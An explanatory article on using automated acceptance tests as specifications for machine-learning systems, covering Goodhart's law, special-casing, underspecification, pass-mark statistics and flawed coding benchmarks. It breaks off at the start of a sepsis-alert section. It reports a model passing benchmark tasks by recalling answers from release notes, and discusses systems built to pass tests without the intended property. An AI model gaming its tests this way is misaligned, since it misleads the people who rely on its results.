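# Automated acceptance tests as specifications for machine-learning systems, and what happens when they are over-optimised

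## What an acceptance test is, and why machine learning leans on it

An acceptance test is a check that a customer and a builder agree on before work starts, to decide whether the customer accepts the finished system. Engineers run such tests on machinery and batches of chemicals as well as software. In software, the check is usually automatic. A program gives the system inputs, compares the outputs with the agreed answers, and reports a pass or a fail.

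Most acceptance tests are black-box tests, which use only the system's inputs and outputs. In an interview for *Automated Acceptance Testing Supports Continuous Delivery* (Linders, 2017), the software developer Dave Farley gives the example of a system that takes orders both through a web page and directly from other programs. A test phrased as "place an order" applies to both routes, and still applies after programmers rewrite the web page.

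A specification is any statement of what a system must do, such as a contract clause, a diagram or a table of examples. The intended property is what the people who commissioned the system want from it in use, and the test is only meant to indicate it. For example, a factory that buys a camera system to find faulty circuit boards wants few faulty boards to reach its customers. Nobody can check that on the day of delivery, because it concerns boards that the factory has not made yet. The factory can check how the system does on a stack of photographs, and has to hope that this is a good guide to how many faulty boards will reach customers.

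### From customer tests to acceptance test-driven development

The practice of writing these tests first owes much to extreme programming, a way of organising software teams in which programmers deliver working software in short cycles and a customer sits with them. Agile Alliance, which promotes this and related methods, dates extreme programming's use of automated tests to 1996. The customer describes each feature in a few sentences, called a "user story", and then specifies how to tell that the feature works. C2 Wiki, a public site where early users debated the method, gives an example from a payroll system. An employee who earns $1,500 every two weeks asks for three periods' holiday pay in advance. The system must issue a cheque for $6,000 before tax, which covers the current period and the next three, and then nothing for those three periods. The programmers wrote separate "unit tests"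 for small pieces of their own code. The customer was responsible for the payroll test, which required knowledge of wages but not of code.

At first people called these "functional tests". Kent Beck, one of the method's founders, preferred "acceptance test" because it "emphasizes the role of the tests over the way they are written". According to C2 Wiki's *Acceptance Test*, Beck proposed the name on the method's mailing list in April 2000, and it became the standard term. A rule from this period, important for what follows, is that the customer should decide the expected answer before the program produces one. InformIT's *Using Acceptance Tests in Extreme Programming* calls the opposite habit "Guru Checks Output", in which an expert reads the program's numbers, decides they look right, and is often wrong.

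In 2002 Ward Cunningham published Fit, a tool that let customers write tests as tables, much like a spreadsheet, and a year later Robert Martin built FitNesse on top of it. In 2003 Beck dismissed as impractical the idea that a team could drive all its development from the customer's tests. Agile Alliance's *Acceptance Test Driven Development (ATDD)* recounts that Fit and FitNesse were popular enough for teams to adopt this approach anyway, and by 2004 it was accepted practice.

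*Driving Development with Tests* (Hendrickson, 2008) follows one feature through the whole cycle. A customer wants users to have secure passwords, meaning at least six characters with at least one letter, one number and one symbol. The team first asks whether spaces are allowed and what happens to existing accounts with weak passwords. The discussion produces a list of examples. The system must accept "p@ss w0rd" and reject "p@ss3", which is too short, and "passw0rd", which has no symbol.

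The team then puts the examples into a table that a testing tool can run, and runs it before anyone has written the feature, so the test should fail. Hendrickson wants the team to see it fail and check why, because a faulty test might pass even without the feature. The test first fails because nobody has connected the table to the program. After the programmers connect it, the tool reports "SUCCESS" where the table specifies an error message. This is the right reason to fail, because the program still accepts bad passwords. The programmer then writes code until the test passes. Afterwards a colleague tries a password containing "&", which the command line treats as an instruction, and finds a case the examples did not cover.

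The example has a second gap, which Hendrickson leaves open. During the discussion the team asks about "p@ssw0rd", a dictionary word with obvious substitutions that might meet the rule and still be insecure. Yet the same string is the first in the list of passwords that the system must accept. The customer asked for secure passwords, but the test checks for three kinds of character, so a program can pass every row of the table and still let users choose passwords that any attacker would try early.

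Some of the method's own promoters later became less enthusiastic about automation. *The Art of Agile Development* (Shore and Warden, 2008) explained how to automate the examples with Fit, a project that James Shore had coordinated. Shore afterwards told readers of the online edition to skip that part and keep the rest, because the value lay in working out the examples together. In *Agile Friday*, Shore (2010) wrote that these automated tests do well in the short term but become a major burden to maintain over the years. Automation is much harder to give up in machine learning.

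### What changes when the system learns from data

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which testers call an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false". The tester knows this is right from the same rule the programmer used, that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400.

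Nobody can write such a rule for photographs of circuit boards, because nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a cracked joint. The builder instead collects photographs that people have labelled "sound" or "faulty", and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly agree with the labels. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing recognition systems, says the central difference from ordinary software is that the finished system contains no rules that lead from pixels to properties, so testers can judge its conclusions only by statistical methods.

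The tester has the same difficulty as the programmer, since without a rule it is unclear where the right answers should come from. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2026) describes this "oracle problem" as a central challenge in testing machine-learning components. It avoids the problem by asking language models about formally defined decision problems, for which another program can compute the exact answers. A factory has no such program for its photographs and relies on inspectors for the answers, so if an inspector overlooks a hairline crack, the test will mark a correct answer as wrong.

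Builders usually divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test data. The system learns from the training data, and the builders use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings. They keep the test data aside until the end, to estimate how the system will perform on new cases. That estimate is only as reliable as the sample. For example, photographs taken at one well-lit bench are a poor guide to how a system will perform on a production line where the lighting changes between shifts and the lens gets dirty. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* accordingly requires test data that are complete and representative of the place where the system will work.

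Two measurements come up constantly. Accuracy is the share of examples that the system classifies correctly. Latency is the time between a request and the answer to it. Both vary from case to case, so a single wrong or slow answer rarely settles anything, and the test has to set a limit on how many there may be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes such a test for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. The tester runs the agent N times on the same task and passes it if

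$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{success}_i] \geq \tau.$$

The term inside the sum is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so the left side is the share of successes. The threshold τ is the pass mark, the lowest score that passes the test. The guide proposes 10 to 50 runs, with a pass mark of 0.8 for a task that should succeed 90% of the time, to allow for some chance failures.

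An agent can also pass by luck. Over ten independent runs, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 93% chance of reaching the 0.8 mark, but one that succeeds only 70% of the time has about a 38% chance. For safety-critical tasks the guide sets the mark at 1.0, which requires success on every run, yet the 90% agent would still pass a ten-run test about one time in three. More runs reduce the chance of a wrong pass but don't eliminate it. A pass therefore gives some evidence that the agent is reliable, whereas the payroll test showed directly whether the program had issued the $6,000 cheque.

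Machine-learning projects still rely on the test because they have little else to rely on. Someone who doubts the payroll program can open the code and find the line that calculates holiday pay. An image classifier has no such line, only a very large number of numerical settings. The test score therefore has to serve purposes that other projects divide among rules, documents and code review. It is often the only precise statement of what the system should do, though programmers have long disagreed about whether tests amount to a specification. Teams also use it to decide when they can stop.

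### The circuit-board inspector

Suppose that 2% of the boards on the factory's line are faulty. A camera photographs each board and sends the picture to the system, which labels the board "sound" or "faulty". The factory wants to ship few faulty boards and never delay the line while the system classifies a picture. Its first draft of the acceptance tests reads as follows.

- **Accuracy:** the system classifies at least 95% of 1,000 held-out photographs correctly.
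- **Latency:** the system answers 99 of 100 requests within 100 milliseconds, at 50 requests a second.

"Held-out" means the factory keeps these photographs from the builder and uses them only to judge the result. The pass mark for accuracy is 950 correct answers out of 1,000. If the photographs are a fair sample of the line, about 20 show faulty boards and 980 show sound ones. The latency test measures 99th-percentile latency, the time within which the system answers 99 of every 100 requests. Each request is one photograph sent for a verdict.

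These are respectable tests. A computer can run both in minutes, they require no judgement once the labels are fixed, and they still apply unchanged if the builder trains a new model. But neither test covers shipped boards or a waiting line. The factory has also skipped most of the conversation that Hendrickson's team had. A list of sample passwords leads someone to ask about spaces, but a 95% threshold raises few questions, and both sides could easily sign the contract without asking which 5% the system may get wrong.

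### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies that sentence to credit-scoring models, where the people being scored may alter the data the model relies on.

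The regularities of 1975 were relations between measures of the money supply and national income. Central banks wanted to control inflation, and each tended to target the measure whose relation to income had so far been steadiest. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopaedia entry written in Goodhart's voice, reports that many of these relations had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. The entry calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so the law is better read as a warning than as a theorem.

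The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had published a very similar sentence the year before.

An acceptance test becomes a target once the two sides agree on it. Among inspection systems built without the 1,000 photographs in mind, a higher score might well go with fewer faulty boards shipped, which is presumably why the factory chose accuracy. But the builder will now spend months working toward 950 correct answers, and the link between a higher score and fewer faulty boards can weaken in more than one way as the score rises.

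## How a set of tests acts as a specification and a stopping rule

A suite of acceptance tests sorts every system that anyone could build into those that pass and those that fail. The factory has agreed to accept any system that passes, so its suite does specify something. It specifies a whole set of systems, though, and gives no reason to prefer one member of the set to another. If T is the suite, the set is

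$$P(T) = \{\, f : f \text{ passes every test in } T \,\}.$$

Adding a test to T can remove systems from this set but can never add any.

Suppose a customer wants a function that squares whole numbers, and supplies three tests: 2 should give 4, 3 should give 9, and 4 should give 16. This Python function passes all of them.

```python
def square(x):
    table = {2: 4, 3: 9, 4: 16}
    return table.get(x, 0)
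```

A function can pass a customer's three tests for squaring a number by looking up the input in a table with three entries. It returns 0 for anything else, so its "square" of 5 is 0. This is special-casing, which means making a system behave correctly on the test inputs without solving the general task. A function that multiplies its input by itself passes the same tests, so the customer cannot tell from the results which function they have.

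If the inputs are only the whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the outputs only those from 0 to 99, there are 100^10 possible functions. Three tests fix three of the ten outputs, which leaves 100^7 functions that pass, or a hundred trillion. Testing the other seven inputs as well would leave only the square function. Tests can therefore be a complete specification, but only when someone can list every input.

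The factory's accuracy test is looser than the squaring tests because the system does not have to get any particular photograph right. It passes if it gets 50 or fewer of the 1,000 photographs wrong, and there are about 10^85 ways to choose which ones. The test does not limit the system's answers to other photographs, and it cannot be extended to cover them all because nobody can list every possible photograph of a circuit board.

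The test is still worth running because the builder has to choose a system without seeing the photographs, whereas a programmer could write the lookup table only by knowing the three tests. If the photographs are a fair sample of boards from the line and played no part in building the system, a score of 950 suggests that the system will do about as well on the next 1,000 boards.

### Can tests replace a specification?

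Programmers were debating whether tests can serve as specifications well before machine learning made the question pressing. In Agile Modeling's *Acceptance Tests as Requirements Artifacts*, Scott Ambler, a consultant who writes about agile methods, calls acceptance tests "executable specifications" because they describe how customers will decide whether the system meets their needs. He also argues that writing only the test saves a team from keeping a separate requirements document in step with it. Dave Farley takes a similar view. His "place an order" test states what the customer wants and leaves the programmers free to decide how to provide it. The consultancy Xebia, in *Tests are Specifications*, adds that specifications which don't look like tests are often too vague and can leave people with a false sense that they agree.

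Ambler's own example of a test used as a specification contains an error. The rule lets a bank customer overdraw an account by up to $500, and the test makes nine deposits and withdrawals on two accounts. One account starts at zero and should end at −$500, because the last withdrawal of $100 takes it from −$400 to the limit. The expected results instead list that withdrawal as refused and the final balance as −$450, apparently because whoever worked them out missed a $50 deposit. A program that follows the rule would therefore fail the test. A reader can tell that the test is wrong only because Ambler also states the rule in a sentence. But a team that ran the test against a correct program would soon notice the conflict, whereas a mistake in a written requirement can go unnoticed for years.

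Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering at ETH Zürich, wrote in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008) that "tests are no substitute for specifications." Even a million tests check only individual cases, and several software disasters happened because nobody had thought of some extreme case. Meyer conceded that specifications miss cases too, but thought that writing one at least forces people to try to generalise. A program can also generate tests from a specification, but it takes a person to derive a specification from tests.

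Meyer later developed the argument in an essay for a computing magazine, CACM's *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*. It opens with a quiz about a function that gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the inputs 0 to 4. Most readers will guess that it squares its input. But the formula

$$-10 + 5x + |2x - 3| + |2x - 7|$$

gives the same five values, and also gives 25 for 5. For 6 it gives 34 instead of 36, and for 1,000 it gives 8,980 instead of a million. Unlike the lookup table, the formula contains no trick, so a builder could arrive at something like it in good faith. Meyer's point is that a specification covers all inputs and a test covers one. A single failure proves that the program is wrong, while a pass is only a hint that it is right.

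The essay also describes one of Meyer's first assignments in industry, evaluating a system that a contractor had written. The contract specified 15 test cases. The program handled all 15 perfectly and "did little else". The criteria were clear, so the company had to pay, but it hired someone else for later projects.

Defenders of tests can fairly reply to the quiz that nobody supplies five numbers without further discussion. Hendrickson's team arrived at its list of passwords through a discussion, and programmers who had taken part would not write a lookup table, because they knew what the customer meant. Specifications also take time to write. Interviewing Meyer in *Contract-Driven Development*, Venners suggested that test-driven development takes less formal thought, since programmers consider one small task at a time and the design emerges as they go. Both arguments depend on a builder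 who understands the customer's purpose and cares about it. Meyer's contractor either did not understand it or did not care, and the company could enforce only the 15 cases.

James Shore objects to automated acceptance tests partly because they take work to maintain, but also because he considers acceptance "fuzzy, social, and negotiable" (*Acceptance Testing Revisited*, 2012). Customers refine their idea of what they want as they see the software, so Shore would have them talk with the programmers throughout, over whiteboard sketches at first and demonstrations later. The programmers would still write tests, but for their own use, to make sure that the code works and keeps working. This approach suits a customer and programmers who work side by side better than it suits the factory, where the builder is an outside company that needs to know when it will be paid. A fixed test protects the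 builder from a customer who keeps changing the request, as it did Meyer's contractor.

### Training as test-driven development

Meyer's remedy takes one line for squares: "for every x, the result is x times x". Nobody can write such a line for cracked joints, so the examples have to serve as the whole specification. Even someone who agrees entirely with Meyer will have to decide whether to accept an image classifier by testing it on examples.

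In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning*, Panichella and Liem (2021) describe training itself as test-driven development. They use the comparison to work out what mutation testing, in which testers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, would mean for a trained model. The training data are the test suite, which exists before the system does, and the training algorithm plays the programmer's role. At first the model fails too many tests, so the algorithm keeps revising it until it stops improving or reaches a threshold the user has set. Developers then run the finished model on separate test data and replace it with a stronger one if it fails too often. Panichella and Liem write both stages as ordinary software tests, each of which passes if the model labels at least 90% of the images correctly.

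The analogy is imperfect. A conventional program should pass all its tests, but a model that fits its training data perfectly has probably memorised the examples, much as the lookup table holds the three squares. Even a perfect score on new data would not guarantee that the model behaves as people intend, because the data may not fully reflect what they want. Revision also differs, because programmers who fix payroll software keep most of the existing code, whereas a team that wants a better image classifier usually trains another one. Panichella and Liem liken this to independent teams rewriting the whole program from scratch.

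*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) describes training as an automatic search through a predefined set of possible programs, guided by examples. It recommends an "experiment first" approach, in which the team designs a statistical experiment before building anything. Unlike a conventional test, the experiment produces a statistic such as an average, and the team can also use it to choose between designs. In one exercise, a function returns the square of a number only some of the time, and the reader has to devise a test that finds how often. One correct answer for the input 3 does not show that the next answer for 3 will be correct.

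Some researchers have tried to restore the discussion that is lost when a test is only a number. In behaviour-driven development, which grew out of test-driven development in the 2000s, teams write tests as sentences that customers can read, in the pattern "given, when, then". *BDD4ML* (Motta, 2025), a master's dissertation at PUC-Rio in Brazil, adapts this approach to trained models. The factory might write: "Given the held-out photographs, when the system labels them, then its accuracy should be at least 95%." A program then runs the sentence as a test.

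Motta had graduate students use the tool on a model from industry. They made few mistakes, about 85% of responses rated the tool useful, and about 77% expressed an intention to adopt it. In a focus group, the people who had built the model said the tool could be useful for agreeing on requirements and monitoring models. These results are about whether people can write the sentences and like doing so, and they don't show that anyone ends up with a better model. The factory's sentence allows exactly the same systems as its first draft, although a manager who can read it may be more likely to ask which 5% the system will get wrong.

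### Equal scores, different systems

If many systems pass, it matters which one the builder delivers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied training processes that can each produce many models with equally good scores on held-out data. They call such a process underspecified, by analogy with a system of equations that has more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in it favours 5 and 5 over 2 and 8.

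The researchers keep the model design and training data fixed and change something that should not matter, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The resulting models do about equally well on ordinary held-out data. The researchers then give the models "stress tests", which measure behaviour that matters in use but that the ordinary test does not cover. Some compare performance across subgroups of the data. Others use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as noisy images, or change one input slightly to see whether the answer changes when it should not.

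D'Amour and colleagues found that the models often differed widely on the stress tests in every application they tried, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Misleading training data, the more familiar explanation for failures in use, cannot fully explain why models trained on the same data behave differently. The paper cites a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. Any model trained on such pictures can improve its score by using the ink, so all of them should share the fault. The differences arise because training produces one of many possible models with the same score, and that score cannot distinguish the model people wanted from the rest.

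These experiments date from 2020 and used models that are now long out of date, but the logic does not depend on the type of model. Suppose the factory's builder trains two versions of the inspector with different seeds, and both classify 962 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. When the lens is dirty, one might still work well while the other starts missing cracks. The acceptance test can't distinguish them. If the builder delivers the better version and retrains it a year later, the new version may perform like the worse one and still come with the same certificate.

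Standard practice makes such differences hard to notice. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 tested it on data of the same kind as the training data. Only 53 included a test on data of a different kind, and 26 reported error bars or a similar measure of variation.

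### Should the builder see the tests?

In test-driven development, programmers can read the tests and often write them. Hendrickson's programmers knew that the system had to reject "p@ss3", which helped them write the right code. Machine-learning developers, however, are supposed to avoid looking at the test data, in case they design for the particular examples they see. Hutchinson and colleagues, who want machine learning to borrow more from software testing, ask how to reconcile the two practices.

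Their answer is partly about incentives. Researchers who compete for the top score may be tempted to cheat, but developers who have to live with a system may want it to work well, and could then be trusted with the tests. They add that this may fail when the developers and users come from different societies. This answer also does little for the factory, whose builder earns money from a pass and will never have to deal with a customer's faulty board.

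The difficulty would remain even with good intentions. The builder has to read a test to learn what the customer wants, but for a trained model, the test measures success best if the builder has not read it. A payroll programmer who reads the holiday-pay test learns the rule for holiday pay, and anyone can check the code for that rule afterwards. But a builder who studies the factory's photographs may learn mainly about those 1,000 boards.

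The usual compromise is to use separate examples for each purpose. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) applies this even to the data used during development. With 5,000 development examples and an error rate of 20%, Ng would put 500 in an "Eyeball" set, where developers can study the 100 or so mistakes, and 4,500 in a "Blackbox" set that they score automatically and never look at. If performance improves much faster on the Eyeball set than on the Blackbox set, the developers have started to fit the system to the examples they know. The factory can likewise give the builder a few hundred labelled photographs and a written account of what counts as a fault, and hold back the 1,000 to guard against special-casing. In *Achieving Guidance in Applied Machine Learning through Software Engineering Techniques*, Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche (2020) suggest that development tools should hide the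 test data automatically until the team needs them.

If a test is hidden and the written account leaves out something the test checks, a builder can do everything the customer asked for and still fail.

### Tests that reject good systems

This happened on a large scale in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. Each problem comes from an open-source project. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. It does not see the tests, which come from the change human programmers made in the original repair. Three experts checked each problem before it entered the set.

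OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, so the flawed share of the full set is at least 16%.

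In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

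Tests like these lower everyone's score, and they can also favour models that have already seen the answer. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem needed a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes, so it passed where a capable programmer with only the description would probably have failed.

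OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, and a review led by AI agents counted 200. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests expected exact class names.

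OpenAI attributes much of the strictness to the tests' original purpose. Programmers wrote them to check one specific change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. They may have been good tests for that purpose. The human reviewers also judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the tests covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. A suite can be too strict and too loose at once, and making it stricter in general would not fix it. The factory's 100-millisecond limit could also be too strict. If the line could wait 200 milliseconds, the limit would rule out a slower system that catches more faults.

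### What a pass mark does to effort

Once both sides have agreed on a test, it also serves as a completion criterion, a condition for when the builder can stop. Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche give the example of a team that decides at the outset that a model must reach 80% accuracy, and point out that this target provides both a measure of whether the model is useful and a criterion for ending the work.

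The builder of the inspection system is paid the same for 950 correct answers as for 990, and nothing for 949. At 945, any five more correct answers would earn the whole payment, so the builder will look for the easiest five, whether or not they involve the faults that matter to the factory. Once the system has passed, another month of work might prevent many faulty boards from reaching customers, but it would earn the builder nothing. A builder with accuracy to spare might even give some of it up for a model that is cheaper to run.

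Whether a system passes depends partly on chance. A system that is right 94.5% of the time on boards in general will still classify at least 950 correctly in about one in four random sets of 1,000 photographs, and one that is right 95.5% of the time will miss that mark in about one in five. A builder who wants to be 95% sure of passing needs a true accuracy of about 96%. A careful builder therefore aims somewhat above the mark and stops when the risk of failing the test is small enough, regardless of how many faulty boards the factory can tolerate.

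Meyer offers another way to decide when to stop. He defines testing as trying to make a program fail, and judges a testing strategy by how many faults it finds over time. In one example, the weekly count of faults falls from 550 to 540 to 530, so the program is improving, but the count is unlikely to reach zero the following week. Managers can use such figures to estimate how many faults remain and decide whether to release the program. This approach keeps testers looking for new failures, whereas a fixed pass mark gives the builder a reason to hope they stop looking. It is harder to write into a contract than a pass mark, because neither side knows in advance how long the process will take.

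Ng has teams choose one "optimizing" metric to make as good as possible and treat the rest as "satisficing" metrics, which only have to meet a pass mark. In Ng's example, any running time up to 100 milliseconds is acceptable, and the team picks the most accurate classifier that meets this limit. The table applies both this rule and the factory's pass marks to Ng's three classifiers, treating running time as the latency figure.

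| Classifier | Accuracy | Running time | Factory's tests (95%, 100 ms) | Ng's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 ms | Fails on accuracy | Acceptable |
| B | 92% | 95 ms | Fails on accuracy | Chosen |
| C | 95% | 1,500 ms | Fails on latency | Too slow |

The factory would reject all three, while a team that followed Ng would pick B and keep improving it. The team uses Ng's rule to find the best system available, and the factory uses its marks to decide whether any system is good enough to buy. When there are several requirements, Ng sets limits on all but one. For example, a device that listens for a spoken "wakeword" should miss the word as rarely as possible, provided it wakes by mistake no more than once every 24 hours.

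An optimizing metric removes the builder's reason to stop at 950, so the project needs something else to end it, such as a deadline or a budget. If accuracy is a poor guide to how many faulty boards are shipped, a builder who keeps raising it may also do more damage than one who stops at 950. To guard against this, Ng advises teams to treat the metric as provisional. They should settle on a first version within about a week, and change it if it ranks one system above another that they believe is better for the product. This is easy inside one company, but when the builder's payment depends on the metric, changing it halfway through means renegotiating the contract.

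European law will soon require some developers to set their test thresholds in advance. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must test these systems before putting them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold allows for the system sometimes being wrong.

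The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 9. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A camera that only checks the quality of circuit boards would probably not count as high-risk.

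Setting the threshold before testing stops a developer from looking at the results and then choosing a standard the system already meets. The extreme programmers' rule against "Guru Checks Output" served the same purpose. The wording of Article 9 does not appear to forbid the kind of revision Ng recommends, as long as the developer sets the new threshold before running the test that uses it.

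## Accuracy tests: how they are built and how they are met without the property

Building an accuracy test means deciding which cases it should cover, how to sample and label them, what to count, where to set the pass mark, and how much to allow for luck. The factory's draft requires 950 correct answers on 1,000 held-out photographs and leaves most of these decisions unexamined.

The test should represent all the boards that will go down the line while the system is in use. The factory can only sample recent boards, so the sample should cover whatever varies, such as shifts, products and cameras. The factory should pick the boards at random, because staff who choose by hand tend to choose clear examples, and a system will do better on those than on the line.

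Inspectors then label each photograph, ideally without seeing the system's answer. If they mislabel 3% of the photographs, a system that is always right scores 97%, while one that repeats all their mistakes scores 100%.

### How many photographs the test needs

Let p be the system's true accuracy on the line, and let p̂ be the share of n randomly chosen photographs that it classifies correctly. The factory's risk is that p̂ comes out well above p by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts a ceiling on that risk:

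$$P(\hat{p} - p \geq \varepsilon) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the error that the factory allows. To keep the chance of exceeding it at or below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and take logarithms, which gives −2nε² = ln δ. Solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of one percentage point and a chance of 1 in 10,000, the numerator is about 9.21 and the denominator is 0.0002, so the factory needs about 46,000 photographs. It could then set the pass mark at 96% and run at most a 1-in-10,000 risk of accepting a system that is right only 95% of the time. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) gives the same figure. Renggli and colleagues built a tool that calculates how many labelled examples a test needs, because they found that even experienced engineers at large companies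 often did not know.

They estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a working day, at two seconds each. Hairline cracks take longer to find, and at 30 seconds a board, one inspector would need more than 380 hours to produce 46,000 labels. Halving ε to make the estimate more precise quadruples the number of photographs needed, while reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it.

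Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is, so it requires more photographs than necessary when a system is good. Scores vary most from sample to sample when a system is right half the time, and much less when it is right 95% of the time. Renggli and colleagues therefore make a rough estimate of accuracy first and, if it is high, use a tighter formula that accounts for the smaller variation. For a system already known to be at least 95% accurate, one such formula, Bennett's inequality, reduces the number of photographs needed from 46,000 to about 9,300.

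### Setting the pass mark

With only 1,000 photographs, the factory can work out the chances exactly. If a system is right 95% of the time, the probability that it gets at least k photographs right is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{1000} \binom{1000}{i}\, 0.95^{\,i}\, 0.05^{\,1000-i}.$$

At the draft's mark of 950, this system passes slightly more than half the time. If the factory wants it to pass less than 5% of the time, the mark has to be 962, where its chance is a little over 4%, because at 961 the chance is about 6%. A mark set using Hoeffding's inequality would have been 989.

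The higher mark also rejects systems that are good enough. A system that is right 96% of the time reaches 962 in only about four tests out of ten, and a builder who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a true accuracy of about 97%. When a result is too close to the mark to be sure, Renggli and colleagues' tool labels it "unknown", and the user decides beforehand whether "unknown" counts as a pass or a fail. The factory would choose a fail and the builder would choose a pass, so the contract should specify which applies. All these figures are for one test of one system. Testing later versions on the same photographs requires a larger sample.

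### A system that finds no faults

Better statistics do not help if accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. About 20 of the 1,000 photographs show faulty boards. A program that labels every board "sound" without examining the picture finds none of the faults, but it labels about 980 boards correctly. Its score of about 98% is enough to pass even when the test requires 962 correct labels.

A builder can end up with such a system without intending to cheat. Suppose a certain kind of mark in a photograph turns out to be a cracked joint 30% of the time. "Sound" is then more likely to be the right answer, so a system trained for accuracy will give it, even though the factory would much rather have an inspector look at the board.

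The factory can fix this by testing on 500 faulty boards and 500 sound ones, with separate pass marks for missed faults and false alarms. It might accept a system that misses up to 5% of faulty boards and stops up to 10% of sound ones, since a false alarm only takes up an inspector's time. By the same calculation as before, a system passes if it misses at most 16 faults and raises at most 38 false alarms. A system with a true miss rate of 5% has a less than 5% chance of missing so few faults. The original 20 faulty boards were far too few to judge this, because a system that misses 10% of faults would still find all 20 about 12% of the time.

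The table compares the program that calls every board sound with a system that only just passes the repaired test.

| | Calls every board sound | Just passes the repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the draft test | 98% (passes) | 92.5% (fails) |
| Missed faults out of 500 | 500 (fails) | 16 (passes) |
| False alarms out of 500 | 0 (passes) | 38 (passes) |
| Faulty boards shipped per 10,000 | 200 | About 6 |
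| Sound boards stopped per 10,000 | 0 | About 745 |

The draft test would have accepted the useless program and rejected the useful system. After the repair, however, the total score no longer estimates accuracy on the line. The useful system gets 94.6% of the test photographs right but would get about 92.5% right on the line, where nearly every board is sound and false alarms are its more common mistake.

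The meaning of an alarm changes much more. If r is the share of boards that are faulty, m the share of faulty boards that the system misses, and a the share of sound boards that it stops, then the share of stopped boards that are really faulty is

$$\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + (1-r)a}.$$

In the test, the fault rate r is 0.5, and 93% of the boards that the system stops are faulty. On the line, r is 0.02, and the figure falls to about 21%. The factory can convert the figure this way whenever it knows the fault rate, and has to repeat the calculation when a new product or supplier changes that rate.

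### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

The same arithmetic applies to hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually judge such models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Like the score on a half-and-half test, AUC does not depend on how common the condition is.

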